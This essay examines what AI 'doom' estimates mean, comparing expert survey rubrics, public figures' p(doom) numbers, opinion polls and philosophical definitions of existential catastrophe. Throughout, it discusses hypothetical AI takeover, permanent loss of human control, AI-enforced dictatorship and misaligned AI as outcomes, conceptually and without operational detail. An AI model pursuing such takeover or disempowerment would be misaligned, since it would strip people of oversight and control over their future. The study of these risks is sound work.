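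The instructions told experts to rate each risk by the highest level that any of its harms reached. A risk is therefore "catastrophic" if it reaches the top level for any of ten kinds of harm. A computer worm that costs companies $150 billion and injures nobody is catastrophic, and so is a pandemic that kills two million people. An event that kills 900,000 people is only "severe", unless it reaches the top level for another kind of harm. The rubric would also give the two thresholds for LEAP's smaller event different ratings, since 50 deaths are "substantial", in the middle of the scale, while $100 billion of damage is "catastrophic".

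The financial threshold is low compared with the others in the table. Hurricanes Katrina and Harvey each did about $125 billion of damage, and the United States recovered from both. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it when pilot testing showed that some AI risks might already be doing that much damage every year. After the change, a $50 billion loss fits no level on the scale, because the severe level stops at $10 billion.

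Even $100 billion may not be high enough to exclude familiar problems. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. If AI progress is slow, LEAP's median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. At that pace, the total from the start of 2026 would pass $100 billion before the end of 2029. AI won't be responsible for all of it, but the MIT question covers harm over five years rather than from a single event. An expert could reasonably add up the losses and rate fraud as likely to be catastrophic without expecting anything most people would call a catastrophe.

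MIT Sloan's reported result, that 18 of the 24 risks were above 10%, assumes business as usual. The table shows the mean estimates of catastrophic harm by 2030 for several of the most severe risks, and how mitigations changed them.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
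| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

Environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Estimates fell most for risks that started high. The experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, or the estimates may just have had more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't distinguish these explanations. They also described the mitigations only briefly, so experts may have pictured quite different policies.

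The 18 risks can't be combined into an overall probability. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance that at least one of them became catastrophic:

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

But the risks overlap heavily. An AI that helped someone make a bioweapon would plausibly belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the overlap were complete, so that every catastrophe from the other risks was also a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one would be only 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

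They concede that the rubric's anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong beside 100 million deaths rather than one million. They add that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, or imagined different routes to the same threshold. Small changes to the anchors could move individual risks above or below 10%, which they call a descriptive reference level. They also say that their definition of a catastrophe is more lenient than the XPT's, with a threshold of 1 million deaths instead of 800 million, and give this as a reason why the tournament's probabilities for 2030 are so much lower, at 0.01% to 0.35%. The definitions differ by more than the death tolls, because financial losses and harms to rights or privacy don't count towards a catastrophe in the XPT.

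The choice of experts probably raised the estimates as well. Some nominated themselves, and all of them rated risks in areas they had chosen to work on. Saeri and colleagues suspect they may be especially concerned about those risks. The results are also means, whereas the XPT and LEAP figures are medians.

In the study's main policy argument, Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. This is easy to accept for a million deaths but less obvious for a $100 billion loss, and readers can't tell from the study how much of each 10% comes from deaths.

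### What thresholds gain and leave out

A threshold gives forecasters an outcome that someone can later check. In Wave 9 of LEAP, for example, the institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count because both models had already been released. Even someone who finds the ruling pedantic can see the reason for it and predict how the institute would treat the next case.

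Even with a numerical threshold, somebody still has to decide whether AI drove an event that also involved human mistakes and old software. It can also be unclear which deaths count. Taken literally, the version of LEAP's question about catastrophe from any cause includes ordinary deaths. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, or nearly 4% of humanity over five years, so the deaths of about another 6% would be enough to meet the threshold.

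The five-year window excludes slow disasters. Suppose AI-driven unemployment and the collapse of health services caused an extra 3% of humanity to die in every five-year period for 25 years. More people would die than in many of the catastrophes the XPT was designed to capture, but deaths from that cause would not reach 10% in any single period. Saeri and colleagues raise a related concern that experts using their rubric may find it easier to picture an attack reaching the top level than a gradual social change doing so.

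The largest omission is loss of control without mass death. If AI systems ran every government and army by 2080 and nobody could overrule them, but people lived long and comfortable lives, that outcome would not count in the XPT or in LEAP's two questions about AI harm. A forecaster who thinks this future is 40% likely and mass death 1% likely would look optimistic in both surveys.

The MIT study only partly covers such losses. One of its 24 risks is "loss of human agency and autonomy", which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines as handing key decisions to AI in ways that may leave people disempowered. None of the ten kinds of harm measures that loss directly, so an expert who feared it had to score it as something else, such as the end of democracy, the abolition of rights or an "existential threat to humanity", which the rubric lists under physical harm. All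 of these share the top level with a $100 billion loss, so the published percentages don't show how much of the risk is loss of control. The rubric may also miss milder forms of dependence. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity, but eighth when the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most.

Some losses of power can be given a threshold. In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index would class as authoritarian by 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, already are. The median expert gives about a 25% chance that the number will reach four or more if AI progress is rapid. Using an outside index makes that outcome nearly as easy to check as a death toll, but the index measures how countries are governed, not whether people have lost control to AI.

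In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of forecasts from four leading AI models. The institute now asks about AI-enabled human disempowerment separately, so a model can give that a high probability without raising its forecast of mass death. The models' median forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people is 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models also forecast smaller disasters, which count if they reach either a death or a damage threshold, such as "100,000 deaths or $220 billion".

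## What do public figures and opinion polls mean by doom?

Most people get their numbers for AI doom from a famous person or a headline about a poll, usually without a definition of the outcome. In September 2026, a very large audience encountered such numbers for the first time. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post on X that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and, according to Axios, drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger publicly backed Coxon, gave the estimate of more than 10% within a decade, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

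Some people called Hubinger's post a blunder, and others called it marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Axios replied that influential people had held the same position for years. It cited Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of human extinction, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20% and Dario Amodei's 25%. Only Hinton's estimate clearly refers to the outcome Hubinger meant, and it has no deadline.

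In another article from the same week, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) notes that "doom" means different things to different people. But the article's chart doesn't show the chance that AI kills us all, because it comes from the MIT study of 24 risks, in which a $100 billion loss is enough to count as catastrophic.

### What the individual estimates refer to

The table below separates some of the best-known estimates into their parts. The wordings come from Axios, Scribner and *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. The last is a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that quotes people directly, in several cases with the interviewer's question.

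| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | more than 10% | all humans die | next decade | AI kills them |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate (2026) | 10–20% | human extinction | not given | AI causes it |
| Geoffrey Hinton (2024) | more than 50% | "the existential threat" | not given | not given |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | not given | not given | not given |
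| Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2025) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not given | not given |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner (2023) | about 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | not given | not given |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind (2023) | about 20% | her own death | by 2100 | she dies "from AI" |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind (2011) | "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | human extinction | within a year of roughly human-level AI | "badly done AI" |
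| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI (2024) | 50% | everyone dies | deliberately left open | AI that runs critical infrastructure wipes us out |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project (2023) | 70% | "AI doom" | not given | not given |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety (2023) | more than 80% | "p(doom)" | not given | not given |

Only Hubinger and Krakovna specify both a clear outcome and a date, but their outcomes differ. Krakovna's 20% was her answer to an interviewer who asked for the probability that she, personally, would die from AI before 2100. She could die in an AI-enabled attack that leaves almost everyone else alive, or AI could wipe out humanity in 2095, after she had died of something else. Her 20% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on her probability of extinction.

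Musk and Bengio also gave about 20%, and the top of Hinton's range is about the same. But the four figures may describe different outcomes, so their similarity doesn't show that well-informed people have converged on an answer. Bengio's "catastrophic" could include a disaster from which humanity recovers, and Axios and Scribner report Musk's figure without saying what outcome it refers to.

The difference between Hinton's two estimates may not reflect a large change of mind between 2024 and 2026. The book's website describes the higher one as a personal estimate, so the lower one may make some allowance for what other people think. Hinton doesn't claim much precision for either. In August 2026, after giving CNN the 10–20% range, Hinton said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports.

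Legg's answer is unusual because the interviewer had separated extinction from human suffering. Legg thought prolonged suffering "quite unlikely", reasoning that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of us would do it efficiently. Legg gave a range for extinction so wide that it hardly counts as an estimate, and added that nobody had a good estimate.

Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, doesn't give a number. Scribner quotes his view that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Even a comparison like this depends on which outcome is meant. The XPT's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause mass death, but less likely to cause extinction.

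### One person, several probabilities

Paul Christiano, who invented the technique of training AI from human feedback, avoided some of this confusion in 2023 by giving different outcomes separate probabilities. The book's website quotes two of them. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, which he defined as AI that makes human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity "has somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years.

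The difference between the two gives a minimum for a third outcome, in which most people survive but humanity's future is ruined:

P(ruined future, most people alive) ≥ 46% − 20% = 26%

The true figure would be higher if Christiano thought humanity could recover from some of the disasters in which most people die. Either way, he considered a ruined future with most people still alive more likely than mass death. The 20% is an upper limit on his probability of extinction within those ten years. His p(doom) is therefore 46% if doom means a ruined future, 20% if it means most people dying, and some unknown number below 20% if it means extinction.

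Neither statement requires AI to cause the outcome. If the upheaval after powerful AI arrived led to a conventional war that killed most people, that would count towards the 20%. The ten years start when someone builds powerful AI rather than on a fixed date, which makes these estimates hard to compare with Hubinger's.

Christiano's more recent warnings have been about losing control. In September 2026, the week he joined OpenAI's board, he wrote that he expected humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence unless alignment became more robust before anyone built it. He added that most people could die if that happened. Forbes Australia reported that in November he told a Toronto audience he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

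A lasting takeover would count towards the 46% whether or not it killed most people, because it would take humanity's future out of human hands. So a headline saying that Christiano now sees a high risk of human extinction within three years would be wrong. It's harder to say whether he has become more worried. The 46% also includes ways of ruining the future without a takeover, "high risk" isn't a number, and the three years start now, whether or not anyone has built AI that makes human labour obsolete.

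### How published lists present the numbers

Lists of p(doom) values tend to omit the detail in the original statements. For example, Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and in Scribner's article he gives a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". Shendruk lists 10–25% in a table under the heading "P(doom)", which her article defines as the probability of human extinction. A reader of the table would conclude that Amodei puts the probability of extinction at up to 25%, but he didn't tell Axios that.

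The same table lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at "more than 0%" and Musk at 10–30%. Altman's entry rules out only 0%. Musk's range differs from the 20% in the other two articles, and without a date or quotation, readers can't tell whether he changed his mind or was talking about something else.

Shendruk prints the numbers to attack them. She argues that a p(doom) is "a hunch with a percent sign" because nobody has measured anything, and that averaging many hunches only produces another hunch. She may be right that no method would make the numbers reliable, but not knowing what they refer to is a separate problem. If two people give different probabilities of extinction by 2036, they at least disagree about the same event, and a reader can ask each of them for their reasons.

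*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* keeps the original wording but describes p(doom) as the probability of "human extinction or similarly disastrous outcomes", a composite that some of the quoted people never mentioned. Everyone it quotes signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so it isn't a sample of expert opinion and leaves out people like LeCun, who thinks the danger is small.

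Its footnote objects to p(doom) because people can give a high number for different reasons. One person may think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, while another thinks it could but won't. If readers mistake the second view for the first, they may give up, and the forecast could help cause the catastrophe. The footnote recommends giving several probabilities, each for a different response by society. It also criticizes people in Silicon Valley for trading the numbers "like baseball cards" when even a 5% chance of killing everyone should cause extreme alarm.

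That last argument works only if the 5% is the chance of AI killing everyone. It would be much weaker for a 5% chance of the smaller disasters that some people call catastrophic.

### What the opinion polls asked

Opinion polls rarely ask people for a probability. They usually offer a few phrases to choose from, and small differences between the phrases matter a lot.

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". A fifth said it was very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" and 34% said it was somewhat likely, for a total of 53% after rounding. The published results for this question have no "not sure" category, and the likely and unlikely answers add up to 100%. On a question about AI's overall effect on humanity, 13% of the same respondents said they weren't sure, so some of the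 53% may have had no real opinion about whether AI will destroy humanity.

The other answers suggest that "likely" didn't mean "more likely than not" to everyone. In the same question, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have called both likely, although the two are hard to reconcile. Only 47% expected AI's effect on humanity to be mostly negative, so at least 6% of the sample called the destruction of humanity likely without expecting AI to be mostly bad for it.

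After Hubinger's post, Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. According to an Anadolu news agency report published in The Express Tribune as *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. But "moderate risk" is a judgement about how much a danger matters as well as how probable it is. Someone who put the chance of everyone dying at 3% could reasonably call that moderate, or even significant.

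Questions about worry are even vaguer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording includes threats that humanity defeats. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which could mean injuring just one person.

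YouGov had asked a stronger version in 2023, when it surveyed 20,810 adults on how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The research group Rethink Priorities pointed out that people answering a question like this could have been reporting at least three different things: how probable they thought the outcome was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt.

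Rethink Priorities asked about probability and worry separately in a poll of 2,444 adults in April 2023. It estimated that 9% of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. In a YouGov poll from around the same time, which set no deadline, 44% called it very or somewhat likely. The polls used different answer scales, so the deadline may not explain the whole gap, but the rise from 9% to 22% within one poll shows that the deadline affects people's answers. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 72% said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

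Asking people to compare dangers produces lower numbers again. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025) let respondents choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and only 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 22% for an asteroid. Two months later, the Yahoo/YouGov poll found that 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity. A person could consistently give both answers by believing that AI will probably destroy humanity and that three other things are even more likely to, but few respondents seem likely to have meant this.

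Most of these questions also don't specify a cause. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. So many people who tell pollsters they fear for human survival may be thinking of misuse, whereas Christiano was warning about losing control of AI.

### Why a share of respondents is not a probability

In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% of people chose "likely". That figure is a share of respondents, not the chance of destruction that Americans see, and it is even less a measure of the actual chance. Headlines blur what the polls measured. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* reported that most Americans think AI "will destroy humanity one day", which drops the word "likely". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented a judgement of risk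 in the Politico poll as fear.

Suppose that everyone uses "likely" for any probability above 50%. Here are three invented publics of 100 people each:

| Public | Probability each person gives | Share who answer "likely" | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 53 people give 51%, 47 give 1% | 53% | 27.5% |
| B | 53 people give 90%, 47 give 40% | 53% | 66.5% |
| C | all 100 give 45% | 0% | 45% |

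A and B would produce the same headline, though B's average is more than twice A's. Nobody in C thinks destruction likely, yet C is more worried on average than A. With this cut-off, a 53% share is compatible with any average from about 27% to 77%:

0.53 × 50% = 26.5%

0.53 × 100% + 0.47 × 50% = 76.5%

If people call something "somewhat likely" once it passes 20%, the range becomes roughly 11% to 62%. The poll results don't show which cut-off people used, and it probably varied from person to person.

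Stronger phrases are a little more informative. If the 17% who answered "almost certain" in Public First's poll each meant a probability of at least 90% that AI will destroy humanity, the average across all respondents would be at least about 15%, even if everyone else gave zero. But some may have meant only that AI will almost certainly be able to do so.

LEAP asked members of the public for numerical probabilities, and their median was 35% for an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. This median is hard to reconcile with a majority sincerely expecting AI to destroy humanity, unless many of them expect that to happen after 2050.

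Readers can just as easily mistake the share of respondents for the probability of catastrophe in surveys of experts. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* opens by reporting that 48% of respondents to ESPAI's 2022 round saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That is accurate, but a reader who remembers only the 48% may think researchers put the chance of that outcome at about 50%, when their median estimate was 5%.

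Shares are more useful for following opinion over time, provided that the question stays the same. The rise from 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll to 63% in Politico's isn't evidence of a trend, because one asked what was likely and the other asked about risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides a better comparison. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. We can't tell from these answers whether liberals now think the end of humanity is more probable or simply feel more anxious about it.

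## When does a loss count as permanent?

Several of the estimates described so far treat loss of control as a catastrophe only if it is permanent. ESPAI asks about disempowerment as permanent and severe as extinction, the survey of AI safety leaders asked about "permanent human disempowerment", and Christiano warned of an "irreversible" loss. These terms come from a small philosophical literature on existential risk, whose definitions differ on whether some of the futures that people fear most from AI count as existential catastrophes.

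### Where the wording comes from

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and by whether they are "endurable" or "terminal". A terminal outcome kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so for one person a life sentence in prison can count as terminal, just as a fatal car crash does. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with a terminal outcome, which would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

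Bostrom described four kinds of permanent loss. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people survive but can never become posthumans, beings with far greater abilities than ours. In a "shriek", posthumans exist but achieve only a small part of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because one regime controls everything. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value. He listed badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks, because it might annihilate humanity or take over and pursue the wrong goals.

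The definition excludes many horrific outcomes. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The result could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation locked into a terrible form. Ord includes cases where a remote chance of recovery remains, and deliberately leaves the thresholds vague. He also includes losses that hurt nobody at the time. If humanity could have become far better than it is now, permanently giving up technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, even if life carried on exactly as it is. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, since the child may not suffer until much later.

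### A dictatorship with a small chance of escape

Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) point out that Bostrom's definition doesn't make clear whether this is an existential catastrophe. It seems wrong to say it isn't, since we should try to avoid it for the same reasons we should try to avoid existential catastrophes. But if we say it is one and humanity then escapes, the loss wasn't permanent after all.

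"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Under this definition, a takeover that leaves humanity only a slim chance of escape counts as a catastrophe even if humanity later escapes. The escape is a separate event, an "existential eucatastrophe", that restores the expected value the takeover destroyed.

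In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) compares four approaches to defining the term and finds difficulties in all of them. The simplest is to count only extinction. Humanity will die out eventually, so the definition has to specify premature extinction. It also has to allow for successors, because the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster if equally intelligent and sentient beings take our place. Even with these changes, the definition leaves out permanent dictatorship and collapse without recovery, which worry people who study existential risk at least as much as extinction does.

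Another approach counts any event that in fact causes the loss of most of the future's value. People living just after a takeover could never be certain that it qualified, because it might turn out to be short-lived. The approach would also, oddly, count helping a stranger across the road as an existential catastrophe if doing so slightly changed who was born and so led to a dictatorship a century later.

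Defining catastrophe by expected value avoids having to wait for the outcome, but someone has to choose whose probabilities to use. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, though only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else still hopes it will end. If they discover the truth, their expectations collapse, and a careless definition would count the discovery as a catastrophe. She avoids this by considering what an event would cause rather than what it would be evidence of.

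The last approach Greaves considers is the loss of potential, which Bostrom and Ord use. If "potential" means the value of the best future that is still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape destroys none of it. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible, many dictatorships still don't count as losses of potential, since they are frightening because humanity won't act that way. She concludes that the most useful reading of "potential" is expected value.

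A small example, with invented numbers, shows how much the choice matters. Let immediate, painless extinction have a value of 0 and the future we could expect before the takeover a value of 100. A permanent dictatorship is worth 5, and escape would restore the full 100. With a 1% chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 6

The takeover has destroyed 94% of the expected value, although the best possible future is as good as before. Greaves suggests 90% as one reading of "a large fraction" and says 50% would also be reasonable, so this takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at either threshold. If the chance of escape were 30%, the expected value would be 33.5 and the loss would be 66.5%, which meets the 50% threshold but not the 90% one.

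### Five futures under four definitions

The table applies the four approaches to futures that someone might call doom.

| Future | Extinction | Lost potential | Actual loss of value | Loss of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and no successor replaces us | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Civilisation collapses, then recovers after 500 years | no | no | no, if a long and good future follows | yes, if recovery looked very unlikely |
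| A brutal global dictatorship lasts until humanity dies out | no | yes | yes | yes, if it looked likely to last |
| Humans live comfortably under permanent AI control | no | yes, if much better futures were possible | yes, if a much better future would have happened | yes, if we could have expected a much better future |
| Humans keep the solar system and AI takes the rest | no | depends on what the AI does with it | depends on what the AI does with it | depends on what we could expect the AI to do with it |

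Only the first row has the same answer throughout, and that answer depends on the words "no successor". A commenter on *Taboo P(doom)* distinguishes a future in which dumb machines replace us from one in which conscious machines replace us and spread a rich culture through the universe. Every human is dead in both futures, but the commenter thinks the second is "maybe not so bad".

A definition based on expected value can count a collapse as an existential catastrophe even if it later proves temporary. If the survivors had good reason to give recovery only a 2% chance, the collapse qualifies, and the recovery is a eucatastrophe. Bostrom would not count the same collapse as existential, because he considers even a worldwide dark age endurable if it passes.

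The fourth future still counts as a loss even if the people in it are comfortable. Bostrom cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose citizens are mostly content, as a well-known example of a crunch. Someone who cares mainly about whether people have good lives might call the same future a success.

In the last future, humans keep only one solar system, while a civilisation starting from here could reach perhaps four billion galaxies. If value grows in proportion to the resources people use, they have lost almost everything. But Bostrom's definition concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI that humans built. Ord also uses "humanity" broadly. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes him as saying that the word isn't meant to exclude our successors. If the AI fills the galaxies with flourishing minds, perhaps little has been lost.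 *Taboo P(doom)* argues that losing the galaxies matters most to total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of welfare. People who see little value in creating extra happy lives may care much more about avoiding a totalitarian future.

"Disempowerment" therefore covers very different conditions. In an extreme version, AI keeps a thousand people alive in a space station forever. In a milder one, it runs a surveillance state that forbids rival AI and the settlement of other star systems, while human welfare rises quickly. In a still milder one, it enforces the same limits with little intrusion. These could be equally permanent, but they differ in how many people live, how free they are and how much of the universe they can settle.

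### Severity without permanence, and the reverse

Severity and permanence can vary separately:

| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | A pandemic kills half of humanity, and civilisation recovers after 500 years | Everyone dies |
| Mild | A global recession | Humanity can never reach one distant galaxy |

Bostrom's existential risks all belong in the top right cell. The death thresholds in the XPT and LEAP cover mass death across the whole top row, because humanity may or may not recover after a tenth of it dies. A question about "permanent disempowerment" covers the right-hand column, down to the mildest loss of power the respondent includes.

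A temporary disaster could even be worse than a permanent one. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates more people this century than we could expect to live after 2200, and tortures them all. They leave no descendants, and life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as large as from extinction. Greaves thinks such cases are unrealistic and prefers to exclude them by adding the word "permanent" to her definition, which keeps attention on the dangers people actually face. However, the definition then leaves out some things that are as bad as extinction.

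### Why a deadline cannot settle the question

Suppose a survey asks whether AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and at the end of that year AI systems run every government and army and nobody can overrule them. Someone judging the answer then could see that humans had lost control, but not whether they would regain it in, say, 2250. If they did, the correct answer would have been "no" all along. Each century without a recovery makes "yes" more likely to be correct, but a later recovery could still prove it wrong.

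It can also be hard to establish that a loss is permanent. Ord dates a catastrophe with delayed effects to the moment humanity passes the point of no return. That might happen in 2090 without anyone noticing, while elections and parliaments carry on as usual. In Greaves's secret dictatorship, people can see the takeover but can't tell that it is permanent.

Extinction is much easier to date, since an outside observer could check whether any humans were left. For every other kind of permanent loss, the judge in 2100 would have to make another forecast. Under the expected-value definition, for example, one judge might give humanity a 1% chance of escape and another 30%. With the values used above and a 90% threshold, they would reach different verdicts even if they agreed about everything that had happened.

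Someone can still have a sensible probability that a loss will be permanent, and act on it. But nobody can score that probability against the outcome the way forecasters score election predictions.

### How people sort the same futures

The clearest attempt to find out where people draw the line is the Effective Altruism Forum poll of 21 respondents. The organiser arranged possible futures on a scale, from mass suffering down to a world in which everyone becomes much better off but inequality grows, and respondents marked the mildest one they would still call doom. About 80% did not count disempowerment as doom.

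The poll also asked for probabilities, assuming that artificial general intelligence exists. The median was 15% for a catastrophe with mass loss of life and 15% for disempowerment without one. The organiser counted only the catastrophe as doom, so he or she took the median probability of doom to be 15%. Including disempowerment would have raised it to around 30%, although medians don't add exactly. Only 12 people answered the question about catastrophe, and some later questions had as few as five answers.

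The respondents were also a self-selected group from a community that already discusses these ideas, and the organiser sent some LessWrong readers to the poll after it opened. One critic of the scale argued that many of the futures in the middle of it are unstable, because people who are powerless and in the way "just end up dead". If that's right, disempowerment is mostly a stage on the way to extinction, and it matters less which of the two a survey asks about. Another respondent counted even light-touch AI control as doom, because it would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-term future.

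One writer on the forum LessWrong has argued for distinguishing between "doom", "extinction" and "existential risk". Someone who expects AI to take nearly all of the reachable universe but leave humanity alive and comfortable could, without contradiction, have a p(doom) of 20% and put the probability of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense at 90–98%. Anyone who treats the terms as synonyms would badly misunderstand that person.

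Other LessWrong users replied that the problem is Bostrom's term. When people call a war "existential" for a country, they mean that the country might cease to exist, not that it might grow less than it could have. One user wanted to use "existential risk" for extinction and "doom" for a miserable future that people survive. Another understood "doom" to include the death of a tenth of humanity, so p(doom) could exceed the probability of existential catastrophe. Because usage varies this much, respondents can't know what either term includes unless the survey defines it.

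### A future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), avoided both words in a survey of researchers who study the long-term effects of AI. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The 44 respondents gave a median probability of 20% that this would happen because humanity did too little technical research on AI safety. They gave a median of 30% and a mean of about 40% that it would happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

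Bensinger's numbers are high compared with those from a 2020 survey of 75 similar researchers, which had a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. That survey asked about existential catastrophe due to AI and used Bostrom's later definition, the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable development. It included misuse of AI as well as systems that go wrong, so if the two surveys' phrases describe the same outcome, one would expect its answers to be higher than Bensinger's.

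One of the people who ran the earlier survey thought the phrases were meant to be basically equivalent, but that Bensinger's sounds like a more likely outcome. Some respondents to the earlier survey may also have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite the definition. The surveys also differed in format and sample. The earlier survey offered a list of answers with 14 options below 10%, which may have made low answers seem normal, while Bensinger asked for a number. His sample had more people from MIRI, whose mean answer to the second question was 80%, compared with 28% among respondents who named another employer.

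A commenter objected that questions about falling short of humanity's potential invite high answers, since people are unlikely to arrange the future perfectly and small differences at the start could have huge effects. Bensinger replied that he had deliberately avoided asking about anything less than the maximum. He wrote that losing 10% of the reachable galaxies would clearly count as a loss, though losing one galaxy would not. This standard allows for small imperfections but is still demanding. Most people would consider a civilisation that flourished across the other 90% a triumph, and a 10% loss is far smaller than the losses of 50% or 90% that Greaves suggests. Respondents who used her threshold were answering a different question from the one Bensinger intended.

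### Whose idea of potential?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that any definition based on lost value ties the study of catastrophe to one group's values. They trace the usual definitions to a "techno-utopian approach", which combines total utilitarianism, a strong priority for the far future, and transhumanism (the view that exploring posthuman ways of living is valuable). Few people would put a nuclear war that kills everyone in the same category as a billion years of sustainable, equal human life without major technological progress, but Cremer and Kemp argue that Bostrom's original definition counts both as existential catastrophes.

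Ord tries to avoid the problem by leaving "potential" open. He suggests that humanity first make itself safe and then take its time working out what its potential is, a period he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't identify threats to our potential before we know what it is. They would separate the scientific study of extinction and global catastrophes from the ethical question of which societies are worth having. They also note that journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe as a chance of extinction.

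Cremer and Kemp themselves give part of a reasonable answer. Almost nobody would want to live in certain futures, such as a nuclear winter, and some disasters would rule out good options on nearly any view of what is good. We can see that these threaten our potential without settling all of ethics. Greaves adds that limiting the subject to extinction doesn't remove moral disagreement. Some people doubt that extinction would be very bad, for instance because of how humans treat other animals, but might still regard a permanent totalitarian regime as a catastrophe. She would keep the evaluative concept and use it to choose particular events, such as AI making a regime permanent, for researchers to study in more neutral terms.

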